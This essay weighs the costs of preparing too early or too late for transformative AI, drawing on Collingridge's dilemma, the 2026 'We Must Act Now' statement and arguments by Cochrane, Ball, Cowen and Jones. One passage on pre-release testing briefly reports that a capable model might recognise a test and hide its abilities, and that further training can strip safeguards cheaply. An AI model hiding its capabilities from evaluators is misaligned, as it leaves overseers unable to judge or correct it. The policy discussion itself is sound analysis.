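# Preparing for transformative AI too early or too late: which mistake costs more

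## The timing problem and what counts as preparation

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and governments have to decide how much to prepare before they find out. A government that acts too soon may lock in bad rules and give up benefits for nothing, while one that acts too late may face changes it can no longer steer or undo.

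Three expert witnesses before a legislature might disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, with one expecting it in three years, another in ten and the third in thirty. Such estimates are called timelines. If the first witness is right, a bill introduced today might become law at about the same time as transformative AI arrives. If the second is right, there would be time for two or three elections and some trial and error. If the third is right, any detailed rule the legislators write now will govern machines that none of them has seen.

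Real experts disagree about as much. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and calling for immediate action (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The economist Brad DeLong, in comments appended to Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), accepted that AI might spread through the economy in ten years but was not convinced it would take less than the thirty years he regards as standard since 1870. The main official review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), finds it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive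 data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The evidence dilemma restates one that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold together. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology now call the first half of the dilemma the information problem and the second the power problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but they had no way to foresee air pollution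 or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but the system is very hard to change.

Technologies become harder to control partly because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out a political cause as well. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms arrive late and fall on everyone, so by the time regulators catch up, firms and users already have a stake in the technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw two further causes from Collingridge's work. Competition between firms or nations can lead everyone to perfect a single approach and stop exploring others. Some technologies are also inherently inflexible because they have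 long lead times, come in large units, and need a lot of capital and special infrastructure. AI fits that description only partly. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but a company can alter or withdraw a model on its own servers far faster than anyone can rebuild a power station.

AI also upsets the order of events that Collingridge assumed. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) contrasts AI with stem-cell research, which moved slowly enough for the philosophical debate to come before wide use. AI is already in wide use, and the paper argues that strict regulation now would fall hardest on good uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating wasteful or malicious ones. Legislatures therefore face the power problem with the AI that people already rely on and the information problem with the transformative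 AI that may follow.

### The remedy he proposed

Most people who cite Collingridge discuss only his dilemma. Genus and Stirling reread his books and found that the literature on responsible innovation quotes him often but engages little with the rest of his argument, which is largely about how to decide well when knowledge is missing.

Collingridge distinguished ignorance from risk. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, assign them probabilities and choose the option with the best expected result. He thought nobody can do this early in a technology's life, and that methods that supply probabilities anyway only hide the ignorance. He advised assuming that some decisions will turn out wrong and preferring those that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake is discovered quickly, does little damage in the meantime and takes little time or money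 to fix. Collingridge called the expense of fixing it the control cost. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them wastes less.

The technology itself should stay flexible for the same reason. An electricity system made of many small units is easier to change later than one built on a few giant plants, though it gives up economies of scale. Collingridge also warned of what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear a shortfall forecast high growth in demand and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, so demand rises and the forecast appears correct. Anyone who prepares "just in case" similarly risks producing the evidence that seems to justify the preparation.

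Collingridge had decisions about technology in mind, but his test also suits laws, because lawmakers decide under ignorance too. It counts against releasing systems that nobody can recall, and equally against passing irreversible laws.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. If no one in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, no one could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. He adds that the mistakes that eventually surface may be trivial, and that some goals, such as finding an AIDS cure, are urgent enough to justify a less flexible route. The objection is a good one against Collingridge's strongest claims, but it is weaker when ignorance is only partial, as Croy thinks it usually is. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors in 1908 could about the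 cars of their time. Croy's own modest advice is to always keep some correctable options among those under development.

The later history of risk regulation supports this middle position. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the United States and other industrial democracies with considerable success in controlling such risks over forty years, much of it in cases where a new technology produced a familiar hazard, such as a known pollutant. The hard cases it lists include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, as those of general-purpose AI seem to be.

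Collingridge wanted societies to move by small steps, but Genus and Stirling acknowledge that problems such as climate change seem to demand large, rapid changes. They suggest that small steps can add up to a transformation, but concede that "the tension still remains". The tension would be worst for AI on the three-year timeline, where there may be no time to take a step, look at the result and take another.

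### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes a related "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than governance and regulation (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Part of the lag exists because regulators traditionally look at whether a product is safe and whether it works, while new technologies raise questions about privacy and autonomy that fall outside that role.

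The pacing problem is easily confused with Collingridge's dilemma, but the two would need different remedies. Parliaments that could legislate overnight might still not know what to enact, while even perfect foresight would not guarantee that they could draft a law and hire people to enforce it in time. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma, which seems right because a government that waits for knowledge then needs more time to use it. The lead time is the interval between deciding to prepare and being ready, and its length determines whether ten years counts as "soon". Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of the July statement, had this in mind when he said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

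### Two ways of being wrong

A government can prepare or not, and the change can come soon or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Transformative change comes soon | It comes much later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| **The government prepared** | Preparation pays, if it addressed the right problem | False alarm: the public has paid for measures it did not need, has lost benefits, and may be stuck with bad rules |
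| **The government did not prepare** | Too late: harms spread before anyone can steer or undo them | No waste: the government has kept its choices open and knows more than it did |

The bottom right-hand cell shows why waiting can be valuable even to a worried government. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) gives a historical example for each of the table's two bad cells. Chesterman writes that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after Christian lobbyists secured a moratorium in 2001, and that governments everywhere are struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. The first example fits the table loosely, since the moratorium came from a moral objection rather than a failed forecast, but it does show how a country that restricts a field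 can fall behind when research continues elsewhere.

The good outcome in the table's left column depends on its proviso, because a government can act in time against the wrong danger and then bear the costs of both errors. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recalled that authorities worried about passengers on early steam trains suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. The table also treats preparation as something a government either does or does not do, which hides most of what people argue about.

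### Five kinds of preparation

Preparation covers anything a government does in advance, from commissioning a survey to banning a product. Five kinds matter here, and they differ widely in cost and in how easily a government can reverse them.

Gathering information is the least burdensome kind of preparation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that policymakers set up transparency and reporting arrangements for the developers of the most advanced AI, so that researchers have evidence. Such reporting may require a law, but it leaves companies free to build what they like, and a government can drop it when it stops being useful.

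Capacity building means giving government the staff, information, legal powers and tests it needs to act later, without yet restricting anyone. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) puts the capacity for early and large-scale action first among its recommendations. It compares AI with an epidemic, in which closing a border does most good before anyone has full information and may do little once the disease has spread. The main cost is people and equipment. Capacity building is easy to reverse, perhaps too easy. Several countries founded AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. Within two years, as Chesterman notes, the British and American institutes had new names and the summit series had turned from "safety" to "action".

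A trigger rule is one that a legislature passes now but that takes effect only when a stated event or measurement occurs, such as a duty to pause deployment once a model passes a set test of dangerous ability. The rule imposes little burden before then, and if the event never occurs, it may never restrict anyone. Choosing the trigger is difficult. Kolt and colleagues observe that the main AI frameworks already contain ways to adapt but do not specify what information would set them off. For example, it is unclear what the European Union would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because legislators who try to anticipate every contingency will miss some. But if the trigger is vague, policymakers will have to argue about timing again later.

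Social provision includes unemployment insurance, retraining and income support. It can cost far more than the first three, and once people depend on a benefit they resist losing it, much as users and firms resist losing a technology. But it does some good even if the forecast is wrong, because people lose their jobs in ordinary times too. How much to provide depends on the expected damage. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting large productivity gains from AI, told Guggenheim (*AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026) that AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade.

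The last kind of preparation is binding rules and slowdowns, which are legal duties or prohibitions that restrict how companies develop or use AI, such as licences for new models and moratoria on data centres. They can do harm at once, because companies delay some products and never make others, and this loss is hard to see. How easily a government can withdraw them depends on their legal form. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, some fifteen months after it was signed, whereas Kolt and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to be difficult to amend, even though it provides for changes to certain key provisions. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, still think the Act answers Collingridge's dilemma. They point to its regulatory sandboxes, where a developer can test a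 system under supervision before selling it and the authorities can halt the trial.

### Arguments at cross purposes

Much of the dispute over "too early" and "too late" is between people who are thinking of different measures. The July statement asks its readers to "understand the economics of transformative AI", which is gathering information, and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", which could mean any of the other four kinds of preparation. It names no policy. Axios reported that the organisers kept the text tight and vague, and the vagueness put Smith off. He agrees that governments must act on AI as a security threat, but he opposes trying to steer the technology towards jobs that complement human workers, because he doubts that anyone can predict which designs would do so.

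The economist John Cochrane goes further, saying on a Cato Institute podcast that governments can react to job losses "in real time if and when they occur". But he was mainly objecting to steering AI and to requiring companies to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan likewise opposed restrictions, warning against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". One could accept that warning and still want more people in government who can test models.

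Sorting the measures does not settle the disagreement. Cochrane doubts the value even of more research, since economists already write many papers about a technology whose effects, he thinks, nobody can know yet. Smith suggests that doing nothing may be the best economic policy. And some people who say "too late" want binding rules soon. Guggenheim reported that when Democrats in the House of Representatives held a listening session on AI in July 2026, a moratorium on data centres was gaining support in the party. The party was therefore considering one of the most expensive kinds of preparation in the same week that it held a listening session, the cheapest kind.

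### What makes preparation democratic

Much preparation happens without voters. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as voluntary. Chesterman stresses that a small number of firms largely decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Scientists, too, can agree on priorities without consulting the public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that much of the world takes no part in the conversation it belongs to, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

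Preparation is democratic when elected representatives authorise it, public agencies carry it out under powers the law gives them, and voters can remove the people responsible. An executive order only partly meets this standard, because an elected president issues it without going through the legislature.

Genus and Stirling conclude from Collingridge's argument that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation. They reason that if everyone is fallible, experts included, a society finds its mistakes while they are still easy to correct through open criticism by the people a technology affects. They also fault him for never saying how to identify those people or how to give them real influence. His own account of learning by trial and error required co-ordination between disparate interest groups, each with a veto. A legislature with thirty years has time for a lot of bargaining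 between such groups, but if the witness who estimated three years is right, the bargaining alone could take longer than the time available.

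## The view that being late is the worse mistake

The best-known recent case for moving early is "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released on 13 July 2026. It says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. The statement ends by urging economists, policymakers and leaders in technology to start at once on two tasks: studying how transformative AI would affect the economy, and steering it "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

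Four economists organised the statement. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab, Ajay Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto, and Tom Cunningham works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Anton Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave to lead Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026).

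Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first to sign the warning. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), including those of Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Some signatories work for AI companies, including OpenAI's chief financial officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. Silicon Canals stresses that they signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit any company to slow a release or disclose its effect on jobs. These employees may see what is coming sooner than outsiders, but they also work for firms with strong reasons to sell AI quickly.

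The text uses "may" and "could" throughout and makes no forecasts, so people with very different expectations could sign it. The list of signatories does show some shift in economists' views, since it includes Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both once prominent sceptics about AI.

The organisers gave their own reasons alongside the text. Korinek argues that if societies have only a few years to adapt, they cannot improvise institutions while the change is under way. "Waiting for certainty", he concludes, "means arriving too late". Agrawal argues that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth depends on how people redesign their political and economic systems today, because the existing ones suit a world in which machines could not predict accurately. His argument, unlike Korinek's, would apply even if AI came slowly.

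### The argument step by step

Put together, the statement and the organisers' remarks amount to an argument with five premises:

1. AI may change the economy and society very greatly.
2. The change may take years rather than decades.
3. The institutions needed to cope with it take years to build.
4. Some of the losses from being unprepared would be permanent.
5. Certainty that the change is coming will arrive only after the best time to prepare.

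Preparing too late therefore has a higher expected damage (the damage multiplied by its probability) than preparing too early.

Few opponents dispute the first premise. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, refused to sign, but he wrote in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he would have used a stronger verb than "may". He objected to the speed, as he does not believe that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare...* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who did not sign either, expects something like "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". The argument holds if there is only a reasonable chance that Hassabis is right, and in his own rewrite of the statement McAfee allows that AI's shocks "might come quickly".

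Speed matters only relative to the third premise, how long institutions take to respond. Schools have to revise curricula, unions have to negotiate and governments have to legislate, and Silicon Canals points out that all three depend on information about which tasks are changing and who is losing out. Five years is plenty of time for an agency that can issue new guidance in six months, but very little for a school system.

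The evidence for the fifth premise is that economists have trouble seeing even what AI is doing now. Brynjolfsson's Canaries Dashboard follows 4.6 million American workers. According to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it shows employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. But the Yale Budget Lab found in June 2026 that measures of AI use had no connection to changes in employment. Economists do not even agree on what "exposed" means. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs people most often call endangered. A legislature that waits for economists to agree may wait a long time. The other side can cite the same figures,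 however, since the labour market would also look calm if AI were having little effect.

The argument depends most on the fourth and fifth premises. If no loss were permanent, a late government could repair the damage after some bad years. This might be very expensive, but the loss would be of the same kind as that from a false alarm. If certainty came early enough, or if some warning event supplied it, governments could wait for it and lose little. The first two premises only establish how much is at stake, and for these it is enough to show what may happen.

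The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that early measures would help. John Cochrane challenges this assumption when he complains that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing." Cunningham himself compares the present to driving in fog. That uncertainty is a good reason to gather better information, but not much of a reason to change policy.

### Jobs and wealth, or catastrophe

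Some people who worry about preparing too late fear mass unemployment and concentrated wealth. Others fear a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Both groups describe the damage as irreversible, but that claim is not equally justified for both kinds of loss.

*AI labour shocks*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that rapid disruption to jobs has become plausible enough to justify systematic preparation, but it does not predict widespread displacement. Losing a job in such a disruption often does lasting harm to the individual, and someone who loses a career at fifty may never earn as much again. A society can recover from most of these losses, though, because a later government can still raise taxes, pay benefits and fund retraining.

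Concentrated wealth is the harder case, since rich owners can use their money to block the laws that would spread it. The organisers evidently have this in mind, since *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists decision-making power among its nine "Grand Challenges", separately from income distribution. According to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, wanted "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces that might leave most citizens behind. Democracies have taxed large fortunes and broken up monopolies before, so concentrated wealth would be very hard to undo but probably not permanent.

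In the safety version, the fourth premise is close to literally true, since nobody recovers from extinction. This version also sets an earlier deadline. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that testing a model just before release may already be too late. Dangerous abilities may appear only once the model is in use, and a sufficiently capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Thieves could copy a dangerous model while it is still inside the company. Further training can also remove the safeguards on a tested model, in some cases for about $200. The article therefore calls for governments to define which systems are too risky to build at all.

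Coordination also needs a longer lead time. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio notes that a perfectly coordinated humanity could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. But governments and companies want different things, so they would first have to negotiate an agreement, which is slow between countries.

The safety version lacks a measured probability. Economists can count jobs, however badly, but nobody has a record of past losses of control on this scale from which to estimate a rate. It would be a mistake to combine the permanence of the harm in the safety version with the visible evidence in the economic one. The finality of extinction is no reason to hurry over wage insurance, and a fall in hiring among young programmers does not show that people are about to lose control of AI. "We Must Act Now" belongs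 to the economic version and does not call for a pause in AI development.

### The missing policies

The most common complaint about the statement is that it names no policies. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, wrote in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (Noahpinion) that if the organisers later published specific proposals, readers would associate them with everyone who had signed the statement. He did not want to endorse ideas he had not seen.

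*A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* is more concerned with politicians, who may overlook the careful wording and hear only that they have to do something. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, and Representative Greg Casar wanted a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process. As a cautionary example, the article cites the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but also increased market concentration.

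One answer is that people can be right about when to act before they know what to do. A town may know that it needs flood defences before its engineers have chosen between a wall and a reservoir. A text that had chosen a remedy would also have lost many of its signatories.

The organisers also have plenty of ideas. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reports that Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities. McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* describes a collection of essays in which Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue for preserving fiscal capacity so that governments can afford to help displaced workers, and Agrawal and Joshua Gans favour regulatory sandboxes. Platformer also includes suggestions from outside the group. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards would overhaul unemployment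 insurance and pay for workers to relocate, and Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested wage insurance and incentives for employers to hire young people.

This is a good answer for data and unemployment insurance, which are useful under many forecasts, but a poor one for steering AI, the one policy direction in the text. Acemoglu has said that he could not sign the initial version, that he helped revise it, and that steering AI "must be a first priority". Everyone who signed has endorsed at least that much, but the text does not address Smith's doubt that anyone knows how to steer AI.

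### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist. A believer gives up little and may gain eternal bliss, and an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however small the chance of winning it. Critics suspect that warnings about AI rely on the same reasoning. If a tiny chance of a huge loss is enough to justify acting, anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can justify any expense. The writer Cory Doctorow titled an April 2026 essay "A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers". He does not think current techniques will lead to intelligence, and he calls worrying about it "at best a distraction" in a passage that Feedbagel's *Cory Doctorow's Critique of AI Doomerism* (2026) reproduces.

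Pascal's wager fails partly because, as *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out, many religions promise bliss to believers and punishment to everyone else, and the wager supports all of them equally. Tiny probabilities cause the same problem in policy. Someone who fears a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new model will end the world should also consider the one-in-a-trillion chance that it would prevent a world-ending plague. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say which is more likely. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* concludes that in such cases people sometimes have good reason to treat the probability as zero.

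An argument is therefore not Pascalian when the evidence can distinguish its probability from zero and from the chance of an opposite disaster. As a rough threshold, Gregory Lewis suggests one in a million in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), because people routinely insure against risks of that size or try to prevent them. The estimates for AI are far higher. Olle Häggström, who rejects Pascal-style arguments in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The economic version of the argument hardly needs this defence, since its stakes are finite and its probabilities ordinary. When the Wall Street Journal asked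 16 leading economists in June 2026, five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to the objection that an invented risk estimate of 10 percent is no better than an invented estimate of one in a billion. He argues that risk managers often have only experts' rough judgements to go on, and that doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and there were no large trials to show which figure was right. Price concedes that the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the system they expected to fail. By contrast, nobody has yet built the AI that safety researchers fear most.

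Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. He offers the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. This limit nearly revives the objection, because it is ten times stricter than Lewis's threshold and nobody could show that a powerful new AI meets it. The principle is more convincing as a guide to what governments should investigate than to what they should forbid.

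How much to spend is a separate question. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can address it and, unlike Pascal's reasoning, can recommend spending nothing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) supposes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time and that spending could remove half of that risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and after allowing for the ten years and for discounting, Jones puts the value of an average person's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. Removing half a percentage point of risk is then worth 0.005 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk.

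By his approximation, some spending is worthwhile if the product of that effectiveness (0.5), the number of years available (10) and the value of removing the risk (0.6) is more than 1, and here it is 3. In the full model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, with no weight on future generations. If the risk is only 0.1 percent, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount is zero. The break-even risk is about a third of 1 percent, so a danger can be far too likely for the Pascal charge to apply and still not justify the cost.

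The effectiveness figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. When Jones ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. He also assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, so his result supports budgets for safety work better than it supports a ban. In his model, having less time to prepare means spending more each year and still facing a higher risk of extinction. With twenty years before the danger arrives, optimal spending is 10.2 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a 0.62 percent risk. With only five years, it is 16.9 percent a year, and the remaining risk is 0.78 percent.

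## The view that acting too early is the worse mistake

Jones's calculation assumes that money spent on preparation buys some safety. People who think it worse to act too early doubt this, at least for binding rules. They expect rules written before anyone understands transformative AI to mostly miss the real problem and to do lasting damage.

### Cochrane's burden of proof

John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, made this case in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published the essay in a collection in September 2024, almost two years before it released the statement he later attacked. Sooran, in *Cochrane’s Law*, summarises the essay as concluding that governments should not regulate AI until people have experience of what it does and what harm it causes.

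Cochrane starts from a passage by Daron Acemoglu, who wrote that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Acemoglu concluded that society should not rely on technology entrepreneurs to safeguard its institutions. Cochrane accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion, because regulators can't foresee the consequences either. Entrepreneurs have no better foresight, but one who guesses wrong loses a company, and rivals can try something else. A regulator's wrong guess binds every firm. Cochrane would rely on competition, the rule of law, the media and universities to find problems and remedy them "as they occur". The law professor Eugene Volokh, who reprinted the conclusion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, described himself as "somewhat more worried".

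On a Cato Institute podcast in July 2026, Cochrane said that economists presume markets work, so anyone who wants a rule should document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how regulation itself might fail. A market failure occurs when competition and prices produce a bad result on their own, as when a factory pollutes a river without paying for the damage. Cochrane complained that the signatories had identified no such failure.

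Cochrane's test counts heavily against steering AI to protect jobs, but much less against the safety argument for acting quickly. A company whose model helped someone make a pathogen would not bear most of the harm from the epidemic, which is a standard market failure that economists can describe before any epidemic happens. Job losses fit less well, since a firm that replaces workers with cheaper machines is doing what markets normally reward.

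His argument about jobs relies on history. When automated looms came to Britain in the early 1800s, skilled weavers lost wages, but cloth became cheap, output grew enormously and the mills employed more people than before. He thinks the best protection against mass unemployment is a labour market in which people easily find new work. Laws that make it difficult to dismiss workers would undermine this, because employers hesitate to hire people they cannot dismiss. A government that rushed to protect jobs from AI with such laws could therefore cause unemployment.

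### Expecting superintelligence and still waiting

Cochrane's calm might come from modest expectations, since he points out that even the biggest technologies of the past never produced growth of 10 or 15 percent a year. That explanation doesn't fit Dean Ball, who was the lead writer of the American government's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the probability of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he guesses that transformative AI will first appear between 2029 and 2035, though he would not be surprised by a much later date.

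Ball fears early rules because each rule limits what later lawmakers can do. Every policy contains guesses about the future, and he expects guesses about AI to be wrong more often than most. For instance, nobody knows whether AI companies will resemble utilities selling a commodity or a monopoly like Standard Oil. Ball thinks legislators who commit to a big plan anyway may bring about the world they were trying to avoid.

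Ball's main example is open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run. He worries about what happens to everybody else if one AI company is worth $50 trillion. Spreading the technology widely might prevent such an imbalance, and rules written to stop rogue AI could worsen it by suppressing open models. He also concedes that open source may turn out to be terrible, which he sees as another reason not to settle the matter now.

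Ball has already changed his mind once. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. He suspected that such models would soon create biological and cyber risks, but was not confident enough about when or how. He promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect, catch their own mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, the same month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Ball supported its successor, SB 53. SB 1047 would have written into law a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which Ball says was out of date before the veto.

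Waiting delayed the law by a year in this case and, in Ball's opinion, made it better. It helped that no catastrophe happened in the meantime, which he could not have known beforehand. His method differs from Cochrane's because he responded to a new ability in the models before it had done any harm. He was in effect following a private trigger rule. He also supports measures that he thinks governments would be unlikely to regret on any timeline, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders.

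### Cowen's ledger and an engineer's circle

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued on 22 October 2026 that AI could stay lightly regulated for now. According to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach as EU Phases in Its Act* (2026), he believes that much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive, so overregulation "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger". He offered no data and did not define too much or too little regulation. Cowen had earlier signed "We Must Act Now", which disappointed Henderson, another free-market economist, who thought the word "steer" sounded a lot like government control. But the statement names no policy, so it is compatible with Cowen's argument for light regulation.

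In Cowen's accounting, too little regulation now and too much later cancel out. That may be fair for ordinary losses, such as a few years of poor consumer protection, but it fails for permanent ones, because excessive rules in 2060 would not help the victims of an engineered pandemic in 2030.

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious, gives a more careful version of the view. It accepts binding codes, even ones with criminal penalties, where there is a credible technical basis for expecting a failure. It objects to rules based on conjecture because they can restrict the very experiments that would test the conjecture, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify the rules. This differs from Collingridge's hedging circle, in which energy planners created evidence that seemed to prove them right, because these regulators would prevent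 any evidence from appearing. A ban on building or testing certain systems could have this effect, but a duty to test them and report the results would not.

Between them, these writers argue that acting too early can delay benefits, aim at the wrong target, protect incumbents, and give the state power over speech and research. Each of these harms could outweigh the harm of acting too late, but under different conditions.

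### Delayed benefits

A rule that delays a useful product deprives people of its benefits in the meantime, and those who die waiting never receive them. Ball expects that within a few years AI will speed up drug development, but a record backlog at the Food and Drug Administration will keep the new drugs from American patients.

The cost of acting too early depends on how much AI would raise growth. Ryan Bourne, who hosted the Cato podcast, suggested that most economists would call an extra half a percentage point of growth a year a big effect, while technologists talk of growth jumping to between 10 and 20 percent. If a rule delayed the extra growth by two years, income afterwards would be about 1 percent lower on the economists' figure. In Jones's example, removing half a percentage point of extinction risk was worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. If the rule achieved that reduction, the lost income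 would take about sixty years to exceed the benefit, ignoring discounting and further growth. But if AI would have raised growth from 2 to 12 percent, the same delay would leave income about 17 percent lower, and the loss would exceed the benefit in less than four years.

Delay is therefore the worse mistake if the benefits are very large and will arrive soon, and the rule removes little risk. But an AI able to raise growth to 12 percent is also the kind that safety researchers fear most, so anyone who assumes the larger benefit should probably assume a larger danger too.

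Cochrane strengthens the case by adding that America can slow its own AI development but not China's. If he is right, a country that restricts AI on its own could lose the benefits and still face the danger. This counts against unilateral slowdowns, but not against measures that protect a country wherever the AI comes from, such as screening DNA synthesis orders.

### The wrong target

Legislators have to write rules for the technology they imagine. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the American think tank EIG, gives examples of how badly people predict technology. The microwave oven exists because someone working beside a magnetron noticed his candy bar had melted. In the 1970s, industry leaders struggled to believe that anyone would want a computer at home.

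Ball thinks lawmakers could misjudge the problem, the tool and the institution. They might guard against rogue AI when the greater danger is concentrated power. They might regulate models by the computing power used to train them, when he would rather regulate the companies. They might give the job to an agency that the industry then captures. Prof serious adds that a government may take false comfort from having acted and stop looking for dull but real problems.

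A badly aimed rule is worse than a late one only if it is hard to replace and does more harm than having no rule. One that misses its target but disappears within a year does little harm. Cochrane believes bad rules last, and cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which he says vague fears shut off for a generation. Prof serious argues that repealing a rule may be much easier than undoing its technical effects, because engineers will have designed their systems around it.

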